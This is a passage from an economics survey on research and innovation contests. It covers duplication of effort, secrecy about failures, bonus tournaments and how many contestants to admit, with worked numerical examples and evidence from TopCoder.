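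Contestants can coordinate without a formal agreement. A laboratory's hiring shows roughly what it is working on, and drug companies may have to announce clinical trials. Matros and Smirnov conclude that a regulator could help by requiring even vague announcements of this kind.

The organiser loses less than the contestants do. If the organiser can use a solution that both contestants find, uncoordinated search still has a 91% chance of succeeding in the first period. If the organiser splits the prize between joint finders, each contestant searches the whole island, spends £30,000 and receives £50,000, for a profit of £20,000. But the second search is then wasted, because it entirely repeats the first. The contestants' profits are therefore a poor guide to how much work they repeat.

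Coordination can also break down when everyone receives the same hint. In Khovanskaya and Sonin's model, the treasure lies somewhere along a line, and each of two contestants can search half of it. If every place is equally likely, they search different halves, and one of them is certain to find the treasure. Now suppose a public signal indicates that the treasure is more likely to be towards one end. In one equilibrium, both contestants search the likeliest third, they divide the middle third between them, and nobody searches the rest. The unsearched third has a one-in-nine chance of containing the treasure, so the chance of discovery falls from 100% to 89%. The contestants are willing to overlap because they split the prize if both find the treasure.

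### Failures that nobody reports

On the island, contestants can always see which ground their rivals have searched. In most research they can't, because failures are private. Akcigit and Liu report that drug companies try 5,000 to 10,000 compounds to find about 250 worth testing on animals. The companies record the rest in databases that competitors cannot see.

Akcigit and Liu (2016), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, ask why firms keep quiet about dead ends. In their model, two firms start on a risky line of research that may lead to a valuable product or to nothing. They can also switch to a safe line, which is worth less but is certain to pay the first firm to complete it. Each firm can see the other's successes, but not its failures or which line it is working on. A firm that finds that the risky line is a dead end switches to the safe line without saying so,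 while its rival continues with the risky one.

Suppose the safe line is worth £10,000 after research costs, and the firms work at the same speed. If the first firm announces the dead end, its rival joins it on the safe line at once, and each can expect £5,000. If the first firm says nothing, it has an even chance of finishing the safe line before its rival discovers the dead end. Otherwise the rival joins it, and each then has an even chance of winning. Silence therefore gives the first firm a 3/4 chance of winning and an expected £7,500. The extra £2,500 comes out of the rival's expected winnings, and the rival also pays for research that cannot succeed.

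A firm that hears nothing from its rival also cannot tell whether the rival is still working on the risky line or has found a dead end and left. The longer it hears nothing, the more likely it is that the rival has left, so the slower firm may eventually abandon the risky line even though nobody has found anything wrong with it.

An earlier version of the paper, Akcigit and Liu (2013), illustrates both problems with figures based on the drug industry. The risky line starts with a 17% chance of being good. After 36 months without news, the slower firm puts the chance at about 6% and switches to the safe line. On average, the firms spend 14.9 years of research on the risky line for each successful drug, compared with 11 years if they shared their failures. The cost per drug is $499 million instead of $382 million. These figures come from a simulation, so they show only how large the problems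 could be.

Firms keep dead ends secret even if the safe line is worth only $1 more than it costs. A firm gains nothing by reporting a failure, so the prospect of earning that dollar is enough to keep it silent. The simulated loss is $19.3 million, or 12% of the value the firms could have produced together. By the same reasoning, very small payments would be enough to get firms to report their dead ends.

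Akcigit and Liu propose paying firms to report failures. Both firms deposit money with a mediator, and the first to report a dead end receives the other's deposit. In the £10,000 example, the payment must be at least £2,500 to offset the advantage of staying silent. The rival is no worse off, because it gains £2,500 from reaching the safe line sooner and also saves the cost of research on a dead end. In the version of the drug example where the safe line is worth $1, payments of 50 cents to the slower firm and 20 cents to the faster one are enough. The slower firm receives more because reporting a failure brings it a stronger competitor.

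The scheme has several requirements:

- The mediator must be able to verify a failure from the firm's data.
- A firm must not gain by reporting late, or by leaving the scheme once it has found a dead end.
- Both firms must expect to do at least as well by joining as by staying out.

The firms need a mediator because a buyer who has already seen the information has no reason to pay for it. Akcigit and Liu don't present the scheme as practical, since the right payments depend on details that nobody would know exactly.

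Paying for failures would be even harder in an open contest. With only two firms, it is clear who should pay whom, but an organiser who offers to pay anyone for failures may attract people who deliberately choose approaches that are sure to fail. Failures are also easier to verify in the model than in most research, because a bad result in the model proves that the whole line of research is worthless. Hooke did fail with sea clocks, but if an organiser had paid him for that failure and announced that the approach was dead, Harrison might have been discouraged.

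Mathematics has examples of both secrecy and openness. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for eight years and, according to Akcigit and Liu, published an old paper every six months so that colleagues would not guess what he was doing. When referees found an error in his first proof, he refused to make it public. In contrast, the 27 contributors to the Polymath Project, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers started on his blog, posted their mistakes as they made them. They solved a more general version of the original problem in 37 days. The problems were too different to compare the two methods fairly, but the Polymath contributors could at least avoid repeating each other's failures.

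### Good problems solved too soon

Researchers would still crowd onto the same problem even if failures were published. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) studies how researchers choose among many open problems when everyone knows what each is worth. The model assumes that whoever solves a problem receives its full value to society, so the rewards themselves are not distorted.

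Their simplest example has two researchers and two problems, worth, say, £3 million and £1 million. In each period, one researcher working alone on a problem solves it with probability 3/8, and two working together solve it with probability 1/2. In a single period, putting both on the large problem and putting one on each problem both yield £1.5 million on average. With two periods, putting one on each is better.

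| First period | Value found in first period | Value found in second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the large problem | £1.5m | £1.00m | £2.50m |
| One on each problem | £1.5m | £1.05m | £2.55m |

Spreading out makes it more likely that the large problem is still unsolved in the second period, when both researchers can work on it. An unsolved problem keeps its value, so there is less need to hurry. But if the researchers choose for themselves, both start on the large problem, because each then expects £1.25 million in total, while one who moved to the small problem would expect only about £0.9 million. The researcher who moved would bear the whole loss from giving up a share in the large problem now, but would receive only half of the benefit from leaving it for later. With many researchers, each one's share of that benefit becomes negligible.

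The loss in this example is only about 2%, but it can be much greater when researchers must pay to move to a new problem, because each solution forces everyone else working on that problem to move. Suppose moving costs £50,000, and the least valuable problem that anyone works on is worth £200,000. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, researchers join a more valuable problem until its value, minus £50,000 for each person working on it, has fallen to £200,000. A £500,000 problem therefore attracts 6 researchers and a £1 million problem attracts 16. When new problems keep arriving at a steady rate, the socially optimal number of researchers on each is less than half as large.

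Hopenhayn and Squintani call this differential rent dissipation. The researchers lose all the extra value of the better problems, whereas on the island they lost everything. Their combined work is worth no more than if every problem they solved had been as poor as the least valuable one. Using estimates of what patents are worth, Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that competition produces about 28% of the best attainable value when moving costs $1 million, and only 17% as the cost approaches zero. However, the inefficiency disappears if moving is free. Because the result changes so abruptly at zero, it is better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size.

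The cause is that nobody owns an unsolved problem. An owner would limit the number of people working on it, as the owner of a fishery limits the catch. Patents don't help because they give rights over solutions, and those rights come too late to affect who works on what. Prizes can help if they draw researchers to neglected problems, as rewards for treating rare diseases have done. They can also make matters worse by concentrating attention on a few famous breakthroughs. A large prize for an already popular problem may mainly draw more people to it, just as the large prize in Block's timing example drew everyone to the faster approach.

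More openness would help with unreported failures, but in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, researchers crowd into the same problems even though everyone can see which problems are open and what they are worth. An organiser therefore needs to know why contestants are duplicating work before choosing a remedy.

| Model | What contestants can see | Who duplicates | What cures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterjee and Evans | Each other's past choices | Both contestants, too much or too little if costs differ | Nothing needed if only the probabilities differ |
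| Matros and Smirnov | Ground already searched, but not the rival's current plans | Both contestants, by chance | Some coordination before each search |
| Akcigit and Liu | Successes, but not failures or changes of line | The firm that has not yet found the dead end | Payment for verified failures |
| Hopenhayn and Squintani | All open problems and their values | Researchers on the most rewarding problems | Rights over unsolved problems, or rewards that favour neglected ones |

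## Approaches as points on a line: why a fixed prize pulls contestants together

Approaches can differ by degree, though the contestants so far have worked on either the same approach or different ones. Protopappas and Rietzke give the example of a contest to redesign a mobile phone, which could be any size from an earpiece to a tablet. If two designs are nearly the same size, the organiser will like both or neither.

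Letina and Schmutzler analyse a tournament of this kind. Two contestants each pick an approach between 0 and 1. One point on this line is ideal, but nobody knows which until the work is finished. The quality of an entry falls in proportion to its distance from the ideal, at a rate b. All approaches cost the same, and the contestants and the organiser have the same beliefs about where the ideal is likely to be.

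In the line model, luck plays no part once a contestant has chosen an approach, so a second attempt at exactly the same approach adds nothing, as when λ = 1 in Block's model. This makes duplication look worse than it is in fields where a sound approach can fail by chance.

### Where the organiser wants contestants to work

Suppose the ideal is equally likely to be anywhere on the line. A perfect entry is worth £1 million to the organiser, and b, the value lost per unit of distance from the ideal, is £800,000, so an entry that misses by 1/4 is worth £200,000 less. A single contestant should work at 1/2, where the average distance from the ideal is 1/4 and the entry is worth £800,000 on average. If a second contestant also works at 1/2, the organiser gains nothing from the second entry.

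If the two work at 1/4 and 3/4 instead, the average distance from the ideal to the nearer entry is 1/8. The better entry is worth £900,000 on average, so the second contestant adds £100,000.

No other pair of approaches does as well. The contestant on the left has the better entry when the ideal is in the left half of the line. Within that half, a small step to the right brings them closer to every ideal on their right and moves them the same distance away from every ideal on their left. They should therefore stand where the ideal is equally likely to be on either side, which is at 1/4. The same reasoning puts the other contestant at 3/4.

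If the ideal approach is more likely to be near the middle, the best approaches to try are closer together. Letina and Schmutzler prove that when beliefs are symmetric and not too sharply peaked, one contestant should choose the point with a quarter of the probability to its left, and the other the point with a quarter to its right.

### Why a fixed prize draws both to the middle

Since a fixed prize doesn't depend on how good the winning entry is, contestants care only about their chance of winning. Each wins when their approach is closer to the ideal than their rival's is.

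With contestants at 0.25 and 0.75, each wins half the time. Suppose the first moves from 0.25 to 0.4. The midpoint between them moves from 0.5 to 0.575, so the first contestant now wins 57.5% of the time. If the ideal is near the left end, their entry is worse than before, but it still wins the same prize. The organiser, who cares about the quality of the winning entry, loses £13,500 on average from the move.

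The second contestant can then gain by moving too. In the table, each contestant in turn moves to a place where they win more often.

| Move | First contestant | Second contestant | First wins | Second wins | Average value of the better entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.75 | 50% | 50% | £900,000 |
| First moves right | 0.40 | 0.75 | 57.5% | 42.5% | £886,500 |
| Second moves left | 0.40 | 0.45 | 42.5% | 57.5% | £814,500 |
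| First moves past second | 0.50 | 0.45 | 52.5% | 47.5% | £818,500 |
| Second joins first | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | £800,000 |

The model's contestants choose at the same time, so these moves only illustrate why other positions are unstable. Once both are at 1/2, neither gains by leaving, since a contestant who moved back to 0.4 would win only 45% of the time. Letina and Schmutzler prove that this is the only equilibrium, whatever the size of the prize, as long as it covers the contestants' costs. A larger prize makes winning more valuable but does not change where a contestant is most likely to win.

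Letina and Schmutzler compare the result to Harold Hotelling's 1929 model of competing shops. In the model, two shops on a street charge the same fixed prices, and customers go to the nearer one. Each shop gains customers by moving towards the other, so both end up in the middle. On a street one kilometre long, customers then walk 250 metres on average, compared with 125 metres if each shop were a quarter of the way from its end of the street. Anthony Downs used the same idea in 1957 to explain why two political parties might both appeal to the median voter.

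### Paying more for a clear win

Contestants have a reason to stay apart if a clear win pays more than a narrow one. Letina and Schmutzler propose a bonus tournament, which works as follows:

1. The organiser announces a high price and a low price.
2. The contestants choose their approaches and do the research. Everyone then sees how good both entries are.
3. Each contestant asks for one of the two prices.
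4. The organiser buys the entry that is worth more after subtracting its price.

Suppose the high price is £400,000 and the low price is zero. The contestant with the worse entry can hope to win only by asking for the low price. The contestant with the better entry can ask for £400,000 and still win if their entry is worth at least £400,000 more (the model assumes a tie goes to the better entry). If the lead is smaller, they must ask for the low price to win.

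The lead is largest when the ideal lies to one side of both contestants, where it equals b times the distance between them. Contestants who work close together can therefore never lead by enough to collect the bonus. The next table shows the choices open to a contestant whose rival works at 3/4.

| Contestant's approach | Chance of winning | Largest possible lead | Chance of the bonus | Expected pay |
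|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 45% | £480,000 | 20% | £80,000 |
| 0.25 | 50% | £400,000 | 25% | £100,000 |
| 0.30 | 52.5% | £360,000 | 0 | £0 |
| 0.50 | 62.5% | £200,000 | 0 | £0 |

The contestant's best choice is 1/4, even though they would win more often closer to the middle. The rival faces the mirror image of this choice, so 1/4 and 3/4 is an equilibrium. In general, the organiser gets the distance they want by setting the bonus, which is the difference between the two prices, to b times that distance. The optimal distance is 1/2, so the bonus should be b/2.

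Moderate mistakes in the bonus do little harm. If the organiser sets it at £300,000 or £500,000 and the contestants stay equally far from the middle, the better entry is still worth £893,750 on average. The bonus controls the distance between the contestants but not their position, which is a more serious problem. Approaches of 0.1 and 0.6 are also an equilibrium with a £400,000 bonus, if the organiser pays both contestants enough to take part. The better entry is then worth £882,000.

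The low price need not be zero. Letina and Schmutzler suggest that an organiser could offer an ordinary prize, plus a bonus if the winner beats the runner-up by a large enough margin. In the example, a prize of £100,000 with a £400,000 bonus still keeps the contestants at 1/4 and 3/4. If the ordinary prize were more than £400,000, either contestant would do better by moving right next to the other and winning it almost three quarters of the time.

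Unlike Block's separate prizes, this scheme works without a list of approaches. But Letina and Schmutzler know of no contest that has used such a bonus, so the evidence for it is entirely theoretical.

The contestants also need to know how good both entries are before they name a price. This can happen in practice. In 1974 the US Air Force tested two prototype fighters against each other, and an aviation magazine published a detailed description of both five months before the Air Force chose the YF-16. Architects' designs are also often public before the client picks a winner. Letina and Schmutzler do not solve the case where contestants see only the quality of their own entry and have to guess how large their lead is.

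### Auctions and what variety costs the organiser

In a scoring auction, contestants can ask for any price once they know how good the entries are, and the organiser again buys the entry with the higher value minus price. The better contestant asks for the difference in value between the two entries.

This gives contestants the right incentive to spread out. Suppose the rival works at 3/4, where a single entry is worth £750,000 on average. A contestant at 1/4 raises the average value of the better entry to £900,000 and earns the difference, £150,000. If they moved to 0.4, the better entry would be worth £886,500 on average and they would earn £136,500. Moving would therefore cost them £13,500, the same amount the fixed-prize organiser lost, so they stay at 1/4.

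The drawback is that the organiser pays contestants £150,000 each on average, which can be far more than their research costs. If each contestant's research costs £50,000, the organiser does better with a fixed prize than with an auction, even though it produces no variety.

| Contest | Approaches | Average value of the better entry | Average payment in total | Organiser's gain | Each contestant's profit |
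|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prize of £100,000 | 0.50, 0.50 | £900,000 − £100,000 = £800,000 | £100,000 | £700,000 | £0 |
| Auction | 0.25, 0.75 | £900,000 | £300,000 | £600,000 | £100,000 |
| Bonus of £400,000 | 0.25, 0.75 | £900,000 | £200,000 | £700,000 | £50,000 |
| Bonus of about £117,000 | 0.43, 0.57 | £850,000 | £100,000 | £750,000 | £0 |

In the first row, the better entry is worth £100,000 less than at the quarter points because both contestants work at 1/2.

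The last row shows the best the organiser can do with two contestants and no entry fee. A £400,000 bonus produces the ideal amount of variety but pays each contestant twice what their research costs. With the smaller bonus, they just break even and choose approaches that are closer together. Letina and Schmutzler prove that some bonus tournament is always best for the organiser in their main model, and that it produces less than the ideal variety whenever research is cheap. In this example, cheap means less than £100,000 per contestant. The organiser also prefers a fixed prize to an auction when research costs less than that.

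An entry fee would remove the conflict. If each contestant paid £50,000 to enter the tournament with the £400,000 bonus, they would break even and the organiser would gain £800,000. However, few people would pay that much to enter an open contest they would probably lose.

Another possibility is to pay the winner only a fixed share of their lead over the next-best entry. *Designing Innovation Contests for Diversity* (Letina and Schmutzler, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, shows that any such share makes the optimal approaches an equilibrium. A third would be enough to cover costs in the example, and the organiser would again gain £800,000. But the organiser would have to measure the lead in a way that contestants could enforce. Letina and Schmutzler assume that this is impossible, and mention Harrison's dispute with the Board of Longitude, in which the parties could not agree on whether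 an invention had met the standard. A bonus tournament avoids the problem because an organiser who refused to pay the high price would have to take a much worse entry.

An organiser who could pay one contestant £50,000 to work at 1/2 would gain £750,000, the same as from the best bonus tournament for two contestants. Letina and Schmutzler calculate that a bonus tournament with more contestants can yield more than this if research costs less than b/12, or about £67,000. They point out that an organiser who cannot verify the work may be unable to make a lone contestant do it properly.

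Very expensive research can also make diversity harder to sustain. If contestants could accept a participation payment and then do nothing, the organiser would have to cover their research costs through the prices paid to winners. The low price would have to rise, making a win by any margin more attractive and pulling contestants back to the middle. In the example, two prices can sustain the optimal approaches only if research costs no more than £300,000 per contestant. Letina and Schmutzler find that above some level of cost, no contest of this kind produces any diversity. This limit matters little in the example, because a second contestant adds only £100,000 in value and isn't worth having at such costs.

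### More contestants and more prizes

With more than three contestants, a fixed prize does produce some variety. If everyone stood in the middle, one of them could move slightly to the left and win almost half the time, instead of sharing the prize with the whole crowd. (With exactly three, there is no equilibrium in which contestants choose their approaches without randomising.)

There is still too little variety. A contestant alone at either end of the group could always win more often by moving towards the others, so in equilibrium at least two contestants must share the leftmost approach and at least two the rightmost. With n contestants, there can therefore be at most n − 2 different approaches, while the organiser would like n.

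| Six contestants | Different approaches | Average value of the best entry |
|---|---|---|
| Social optimum | 6 | £966,667 |
| Fixed prize, least duplication | 4 | £950,000 |
| Fixed prize, two contestants on each approach | 3 | £933,333 |

The loss in quality from duplication shrinks as the contest grows, even if the duplication does not. With 100 contestants, one equilibrium has 50 pairs, so half of the attempts repeat someone else's. The best entry is then worth £996,000 on average, compared with £998,000 if all 100 approaches were different. Counting repeated entries would therefore overstate the loss in quality, because nearly all the waste is in research costs.

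A second prize makes duplication worse. The US defence research agency DARPA offered a single $2 million prize in its 2005 contest for driverless vehicles, but added prizes of $1 million and $500,000 for the runners-up in 2007. In Letina and Schmutzler's model, a contestant loses less by choosing an approach close to a winning rival's if there is a prize for second place. At least three contestants then share each of the outermost approaches, so n contestants try at most n − 4 different approaches. Six contestants would try at most two, and the best entry would be worth at most £900,000 on average.

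This result does not settle how many prizes an organiser should offer. The usual arguments for several prizes concern effort, differences in ability and contestants' dislike of risk, all of which the model leaves out.

### Contestants with different skills

In Letina and Schmutzler's model, contestants can move along the line for free. In Protopappas and Rietzke's, moving away from a specialism is costly, so the size of a fixed prize matters. Suppose two contestants specialise at 0.1 and 0.9, and moving a distance d costs £400,000 × d². With no prize, they stay where they are. With a prize of £160,000, they move to 0.2 and 0.8, the best outcome once the cost of moving is included. With a prize of £400,000, they move to 0.35 and 0.65, which is too close together, so a larger prize is not always better.

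Contestants may also differ in what it costs them to produce good work. In *Allocating Ideas*, Ganuza and Hauk (2006) study two contestants who each choose how much effort to make and whether to submit a radical design or a conservative one, which is more likely to suit the organiser. The organiser learns which design they prefer only when they see the entries. Ganuza and Hauk find that the contestant with lower costs is more likely to choose the conservative design, and that the two designs are sure to differ only if the gap in costs is neither too small nor too large.

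The reason is that contestants with the same design have to compete on effort alone. In the working paper of the same title, Ganuza and Hauk (2002) calculate that when two equally efficient contestants choose the same design, each has an even chance of winning but spends a quarter of the prize on effort, leaving an expected profit of a quarter of the prize. Choosing a different design reduces this competition because the organiser's taste then partly decides the winner.

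Suppose the organiser has an 80% chance of preferring the conservative design. A contestant with higher costs switches to the radical design if their expected share of the prize from competing on effort is below 20%.

| Higher cost as a multiple of the lower | High-cost contestant's share if designs match | Low-cost contestant's share if designs match | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | Both choose the conservative design |
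| 1.5 | 16% | 36% | The low-cost contestant plays safe and the other is radical |
| 10 | 1% | 83% | The low-cost contestant tries to match the other, who tries to avoid it |

In the last row, the stronger contestant is so likely to win on effort that they want both designs to be the same. The weaker one wants them to differ, so each has to be unpredictable. The stronger contestant chooses the conservative design about 80% of the time and the weaker one about 4%, so the designs differ in roughly 78% of contests. If the organiser were less than 75% likely to prefer the conservative design, two equally efficient contestants could also choose different designs, and either might choose the radical one.

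Earlier research on tournaments recommended inviting the two contestants with the lowest costs. Ganuza and Hauk conclude that an organiser who cares mainly about the type of design may do better to invite one strong contestant and one noticeably weaker one. The resulting variety in designs reduces effort. If design and quality count equally, contestants with different designs put in half as much effort as they would with the same design.

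Ganuza and Hauk illustrate the choice with Florence's 1401 contest for its baptistery doors. Lorenzo Ghiberti's panel was partly Gothic, while Filippo Brunelleschi's was more modern. According to Ganuza and Hauk, the judges thought the two equally good and chose Ghiberti's because it was easier to understand. The example shows how taste can decide a contest, but it doesn't test the model because it doesn't include which sculptor had lower costs.

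### Contestants who disagree

Letina and Schmutzler's result about fixed prizes depends heavily on contestants sharing the same beliefs about which approaches are promising. They say in a footnote that real contestants are likely to disagree about this, and that even a fixed prize would then produce some diversity.

Suppose there are two approaches, A and B, and exactly one will produce the better entry. If both contestants think A has a 60% chance of being better, both choose it. Each then has a 50% chance of winning, and switching to B would lower that to 40%. Now suppose the second contestant instead thinks B has a 60% chance of being better. They expect a 60% chance of winning with B and a 50% chance if they join the first contestant on A, so they choose B. The organiser gets both approaches without paying a bonus.

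Disagreement can also help on the line. Suppose one contestant thinks the ideal is equally likely to be above or below 0.4, the other thinks the same about 0.6, and each assumes the rival shares their view. They work at 0.4 and 0.6. If the ideal is in fact equally likely to be anywhere on the line, the better entry is worth £864,000 on average. This is almost two thirds of the way from the £800,000 of a crowded contest to the £900,000 of the optimum.

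This diversity can easily disappear if the contestants learn each other's plans. Someone at 0.4 who discovers that their rival is at 0.6 can win more often by moving closer, even if their beliefs haven't changed, and the rival has the same reason to move towards them. Disagreement protects diversity more reliably when approaches are so distinct that a contestant cannot move part of the way, as with A and B. It protects diversity much less if contestants formed their views from the same evidence, which is a particular concern in alignment research.

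## The number of contestants and the division of the prize

In most of the models so far, contestants choose an approach but not how hard to work on it. An organiser who admits more people gets more attempts, but each contestant has a smaller chance of winning and so less reason to make an effort. Economists studying research tournaments in the 1990s gave the loss of effort so much weight that some recommended admitting only two contestants.

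Organisers have mostly let large numbers of contestants enter. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) gives the example of Netflix's $1 million contest for better film recommendations, which drew entries from 5,169 individuals and teams.

### Effort against extra draws

A possible justification for large contests comes from Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*. One part of their model covers problems such as designing a logo, where contestants are equally able but cannot predict the organiser's taste. The value of an entry is a fixed amount, plus θ ln e for the effort e that went into it, plus luck. The number μ measures how widely luck varies. If n contestants compete for a single prize A, and effort is measured in pounds, each spends

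e = Aθ(n − 1) / (μn²).

In a large contest, doubling the number of contestants roughly halves the effort each one makes. But the luckiest of n entries beats the average one by μ ln n, which grows with n. In the table, the prize and θ are both £100,000 and μ is £150,000. The last two columns show changes from a contest with two contestants.

| Contestants | Effort by each | Total effort | Change in average entry | Change in best entry |
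|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | £16,700 | £33,300 | – | – |
| 5 | £10,700 | £53,300 | −£44,600 | +£92,800 |
| 10 | £6,000 | £60,000 | −£102,200 | +£139,300 |
| 20 | £3,200 | £63,300 | −£166,100 | +£179,300 |

As the number of contestants grows, the typical entry gets steadily worse but the best entry gets better. An organiser who will use only the best entry should therefore admit all twenty contestants, while one who cares about the average quality of entries should admit fewer.

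A large contest has less advantage when luck matters less. When μ is £80,000, a sixth contestant would improve the best entry by only about £400, and a seventh would make it worse. But the organiser doesn't need to turn anyone away, because five contestants spend the whole prize between them and a sixth would expect to lose money. Terwiesch and Xu prove that free entry is always best for this kind of problem if the organiser wants only the best entry.

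They reach the same conclusion for trial-and-error research, where contestants run experiments and submit their best result. Suppose the prize is £100,000 and an experiment costs £1,000. With two contestants, each runs 25 experiments. With ten, each runs only nine, but the total rises from 50 to 90.

Skill matters more in routine engineering problems, where each contestant knows their own expertise and luck doesn't affect the results. For these problems, free entry is sure to be best only if expertise varies enough relative to the return to effort. In one version of the model, the measure of that variation must be at least θ/2.

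Terwiesch and Xu describe the benefit of a larger contest as diversity, but their contestants do not choose between approaches. Each new contestant adds another independent draw. If the twenty contestants in the table worked in pairs on ten approaches, and the approach alone determined an entry's luck, the best entry would be worth about £104,000 less for the same effort. That loss would cancel more than half the gain from having twenty contestants instead of two, so crowding weakens the case for open entry.

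### Evidence from programming contests

Boudreau and colleagues tested the trade-off with data from TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. Contestants have 75 minutes to solve three problems, and software scores their programs for correctness and speed. TopCoder divides the entrants, often several hundred, into virtual rooms of up to 20, and contestants compete mainly within their own room. Contestants in different rooms work on the same problems but face slightly different numbers of rivals, partly because entrants rarely divide evenly into twenties and some fail to turn up.

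The study covers 645 problems set between 2001 and 2007. It has 9,661 observations, each recording one room's results on one problem, and 99% of them come from rooms of 15 to 20 people. The researchers compared rooms working on the same problem and adjusted for differences in contestants' skill ratings. To measure uncertainty, they used TopCoder's classification of problems into areas such as geometry or graph theory. About half the problems each belonged to a single area, and these usually had a standard method. Problems that combined areas were less predictable.

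| Effect of one more contestant, in points | All problems | Single area | Several areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score in the room | −4.6 | −8.1 | −2.3 |
| Top score in the room | −0.9 | −5.5 | +2.2 |

Five more contestants lowered the average score, which was about 283 points across rooms, by about 8%. The fall in the top score across all problems was too small to distinguish from zero. Scores at the 90th percentile fell by 9.4 points for each added contestant, so the top score fell much less than the scores just below it. Boudreau and colleagues interpret this as the extra chances at a high score offsetting the loss of effort.

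The contrast between the two kinds of problem supports Terwiesch and Xu's argument. Going from 15 to 20 contestants lowered the top score by about 27 points on single-area problems and raised it by about 11 on the other, more uncertain problems. The evidence that the two kinds differ is fairly strong. The evidence that more contestants improve the top score on uncertain problems is weaker, since the gain of 2.2 points per added contestant could be due to chance, given the reported standard errors.

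These contests also differ greatly from open research. Everyone works for the same 75 minutes, so "effort" means concentration, and nobody can respond to a larger field by spending fewer months or less money on the problem. Professional designers wrote the problems and knew they could be solved. The data contain scores but not methods, so they cannot show whether extra contestants tried anything new. The only hint is one contestant's later comment on a problem about basketball tactics, which 338 people opened and 47 solved: "almost everybody solved it differently".

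### Who responds to more rivals

Contestants' responses to another rival vary widely around the average. A model by the economists Benny Moldovanu and Aner Sela predicts that weak contestants will hardly react, since they had little chance of winning anyway. Contestants of middling ability will ease off, because the newcomer is probably about as good as they are. The very best will work harder, since they expect to win and are able to put in more effort to stay ahead.

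Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, found this pattern at TopCoder. They studied 2,775 people in 755 contests with cash prizes between 2005 and 2007, when the company assigned contestants to rooms at random. They estimated how scores changed with the number of rivals at each skill level, without assuming the shape of the relationship. When a room grew from 17 to 19 people, the scores of the least skilled contestants barely changed, the scores of those in the middle fell, and the scores of the most skilled rose. Only about 5% of the observations came from contestants skilled enough for additional rivals to raise their scores.

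The researchers then fitted Moldovanu and Sela's model to the data and used it to simulate rooms of different sizes. Going from 14 to 25 contestants lowered the mean score by 41 points and raised the maximum by 386, or about 35 points for each added contestant. The 2011 study, however, found almost no change in the actual top score. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the simulated maximum describes exceptionally skilled contestants, who are absent from most rooms. The simulation also goes beyond the data, in which every room had 15 to 20 people.

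Larger fields discourage contestants of middling ability, which matters more than the average effect suggests when an organiser wants many approaches explored. If one of these contestants has an unusual approach, they are less likely to develop it properly in a larger field. Neither TopCoder study can show how often this happens.

### How many searchers are enough

A recent model leads to the opposite conclusion from Terwiesch and Xu's for some kinds of trial and error. In *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026), contestants look at each result before deciding whether to pay for another draw. If N contestants compete for a prize W, each draw costs c, and the number of draws is unlimited, each contestant stops at the first result in the top fraction Nc/W of possible results.

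Suppose the prize is £100,000 and each draw costs £1,000. Two contestants each keep drawing until they get a result in the top 2%, which takes 50 draws on average. Ten contestants each stop at a result in the top 10%, which takes ten draws on average. In both contests, the contestants make an average of 100 draws in total and spend £100,000, the same as the prize, but the winning result is at the 99.3rd percentile on average with two contestants and the 99.1st with ten. Ozdenoren and Erkurt prove that two contestants are always best in this case, whatever the distribution of quality, if the organiser sets the prize accordingly.

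The difference comes from when contestants can stop. In Terwiesch and Xu's version, contestants decide how many experiments to run before seeing any results, and a larger field runs more experiments in total. Here they can stop after seeing results, and a larger field runs the same total number of experiments, but contestants settle for worse results.

A deadline changes this, because contestants can no longer search for as long as they like. The next table shows how good a result must be for a contestant to stop searching, with the same prize and cost. In the last column, each contestant can make at most two draws and submits the better one.

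| Contestants | Stops at, with unlimited draws | Stops at, with at most two draws |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Top 2% | Top 10.3% |
| 3 | Top 3% | Top 7.6% |
| 10 | Top 10% | Top 4.2% |
| 50 | Top 50% | Top 5.4% |
| 90 | Top 90% | Top 88.9% |

When contestants have two draws, the standard they set for stopping after the first initially rises as the field grows. A moderately good first result is likely to lose to one of nine rivals, so it is worth trying again. In a very large field, the chance of winning is too small to justify a second try, and contestants settle for almost any first result. Ozdenoren and Erkurt prove that the standard always rises and then falls, although one of the two phases may be missing. Their result corrects a 1995 paper by Curtis Taylor, which held that more contestants always lower the standard. Taylor's paper is one of the sources of the traditional advice to keep contests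 small.

When each contestant can make only a few attempts and a few results are far better than the rest, it can be best to have many contestants, because the organiser needs more people to find an exceptional result. These conditions describe many research problems better than unlimited search does. But every attempt in the model is an independent draw from the same pool, so a tenth contestant is as likely as the first to find something new. Extra contestants would add less if they all started from the same few ideas.

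### Stronger competition between firms

"More competition" can mean more competitors or fiercer rivalry between the same ones, and the two can have different effects. *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) separates them in a model where firms choose which research projects to develop. Only one of the many projects will work, and each is equally likely to be the right one, but some cost more than others. Each firm can develop as many as it likes. Firms that develop the right project get the innovation and compete to sell it, while the other firms can no longer compete.

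Suppose there are 100 projects, each with a 1% chance of being right. The cheapest costs £10,000, and each one after that costs £20,000 more than the last. Three firms each earn £10 million if nobody innovates. If only one firm innovates, it earns £100 million. If two do, they earn £30 million each, and if all three do, they earn £14 million each.

A firm that develops a project nobody else has chosen stands to gain £90 million, net of the £10 million in existing earnings that success would replace. It will pay up to 1% of that gain, or £900,000. A second firm will join only if the project costs less than £300,000, and a third only if it costs less than £140,000, so all three firms pursue the cheap projects and leave the expensive ones undeveloped.

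| Market | Projects tried by at least one firm | By at least two | By all three | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms | 45 | 15 | 7 | 67 |
| Two firms after a merger | 40 | 15 | – | 55 |
| Three firms, stronger competition | 48 | 10 | 4 | 62 |

In the second row, two of the three firms have merged, and each of the two remaining firms earns £20 million if nobody innovates. They have more to lose from replacing their existing products, so they try fewer projects. They also duplicate less work, because there are fewer of them.

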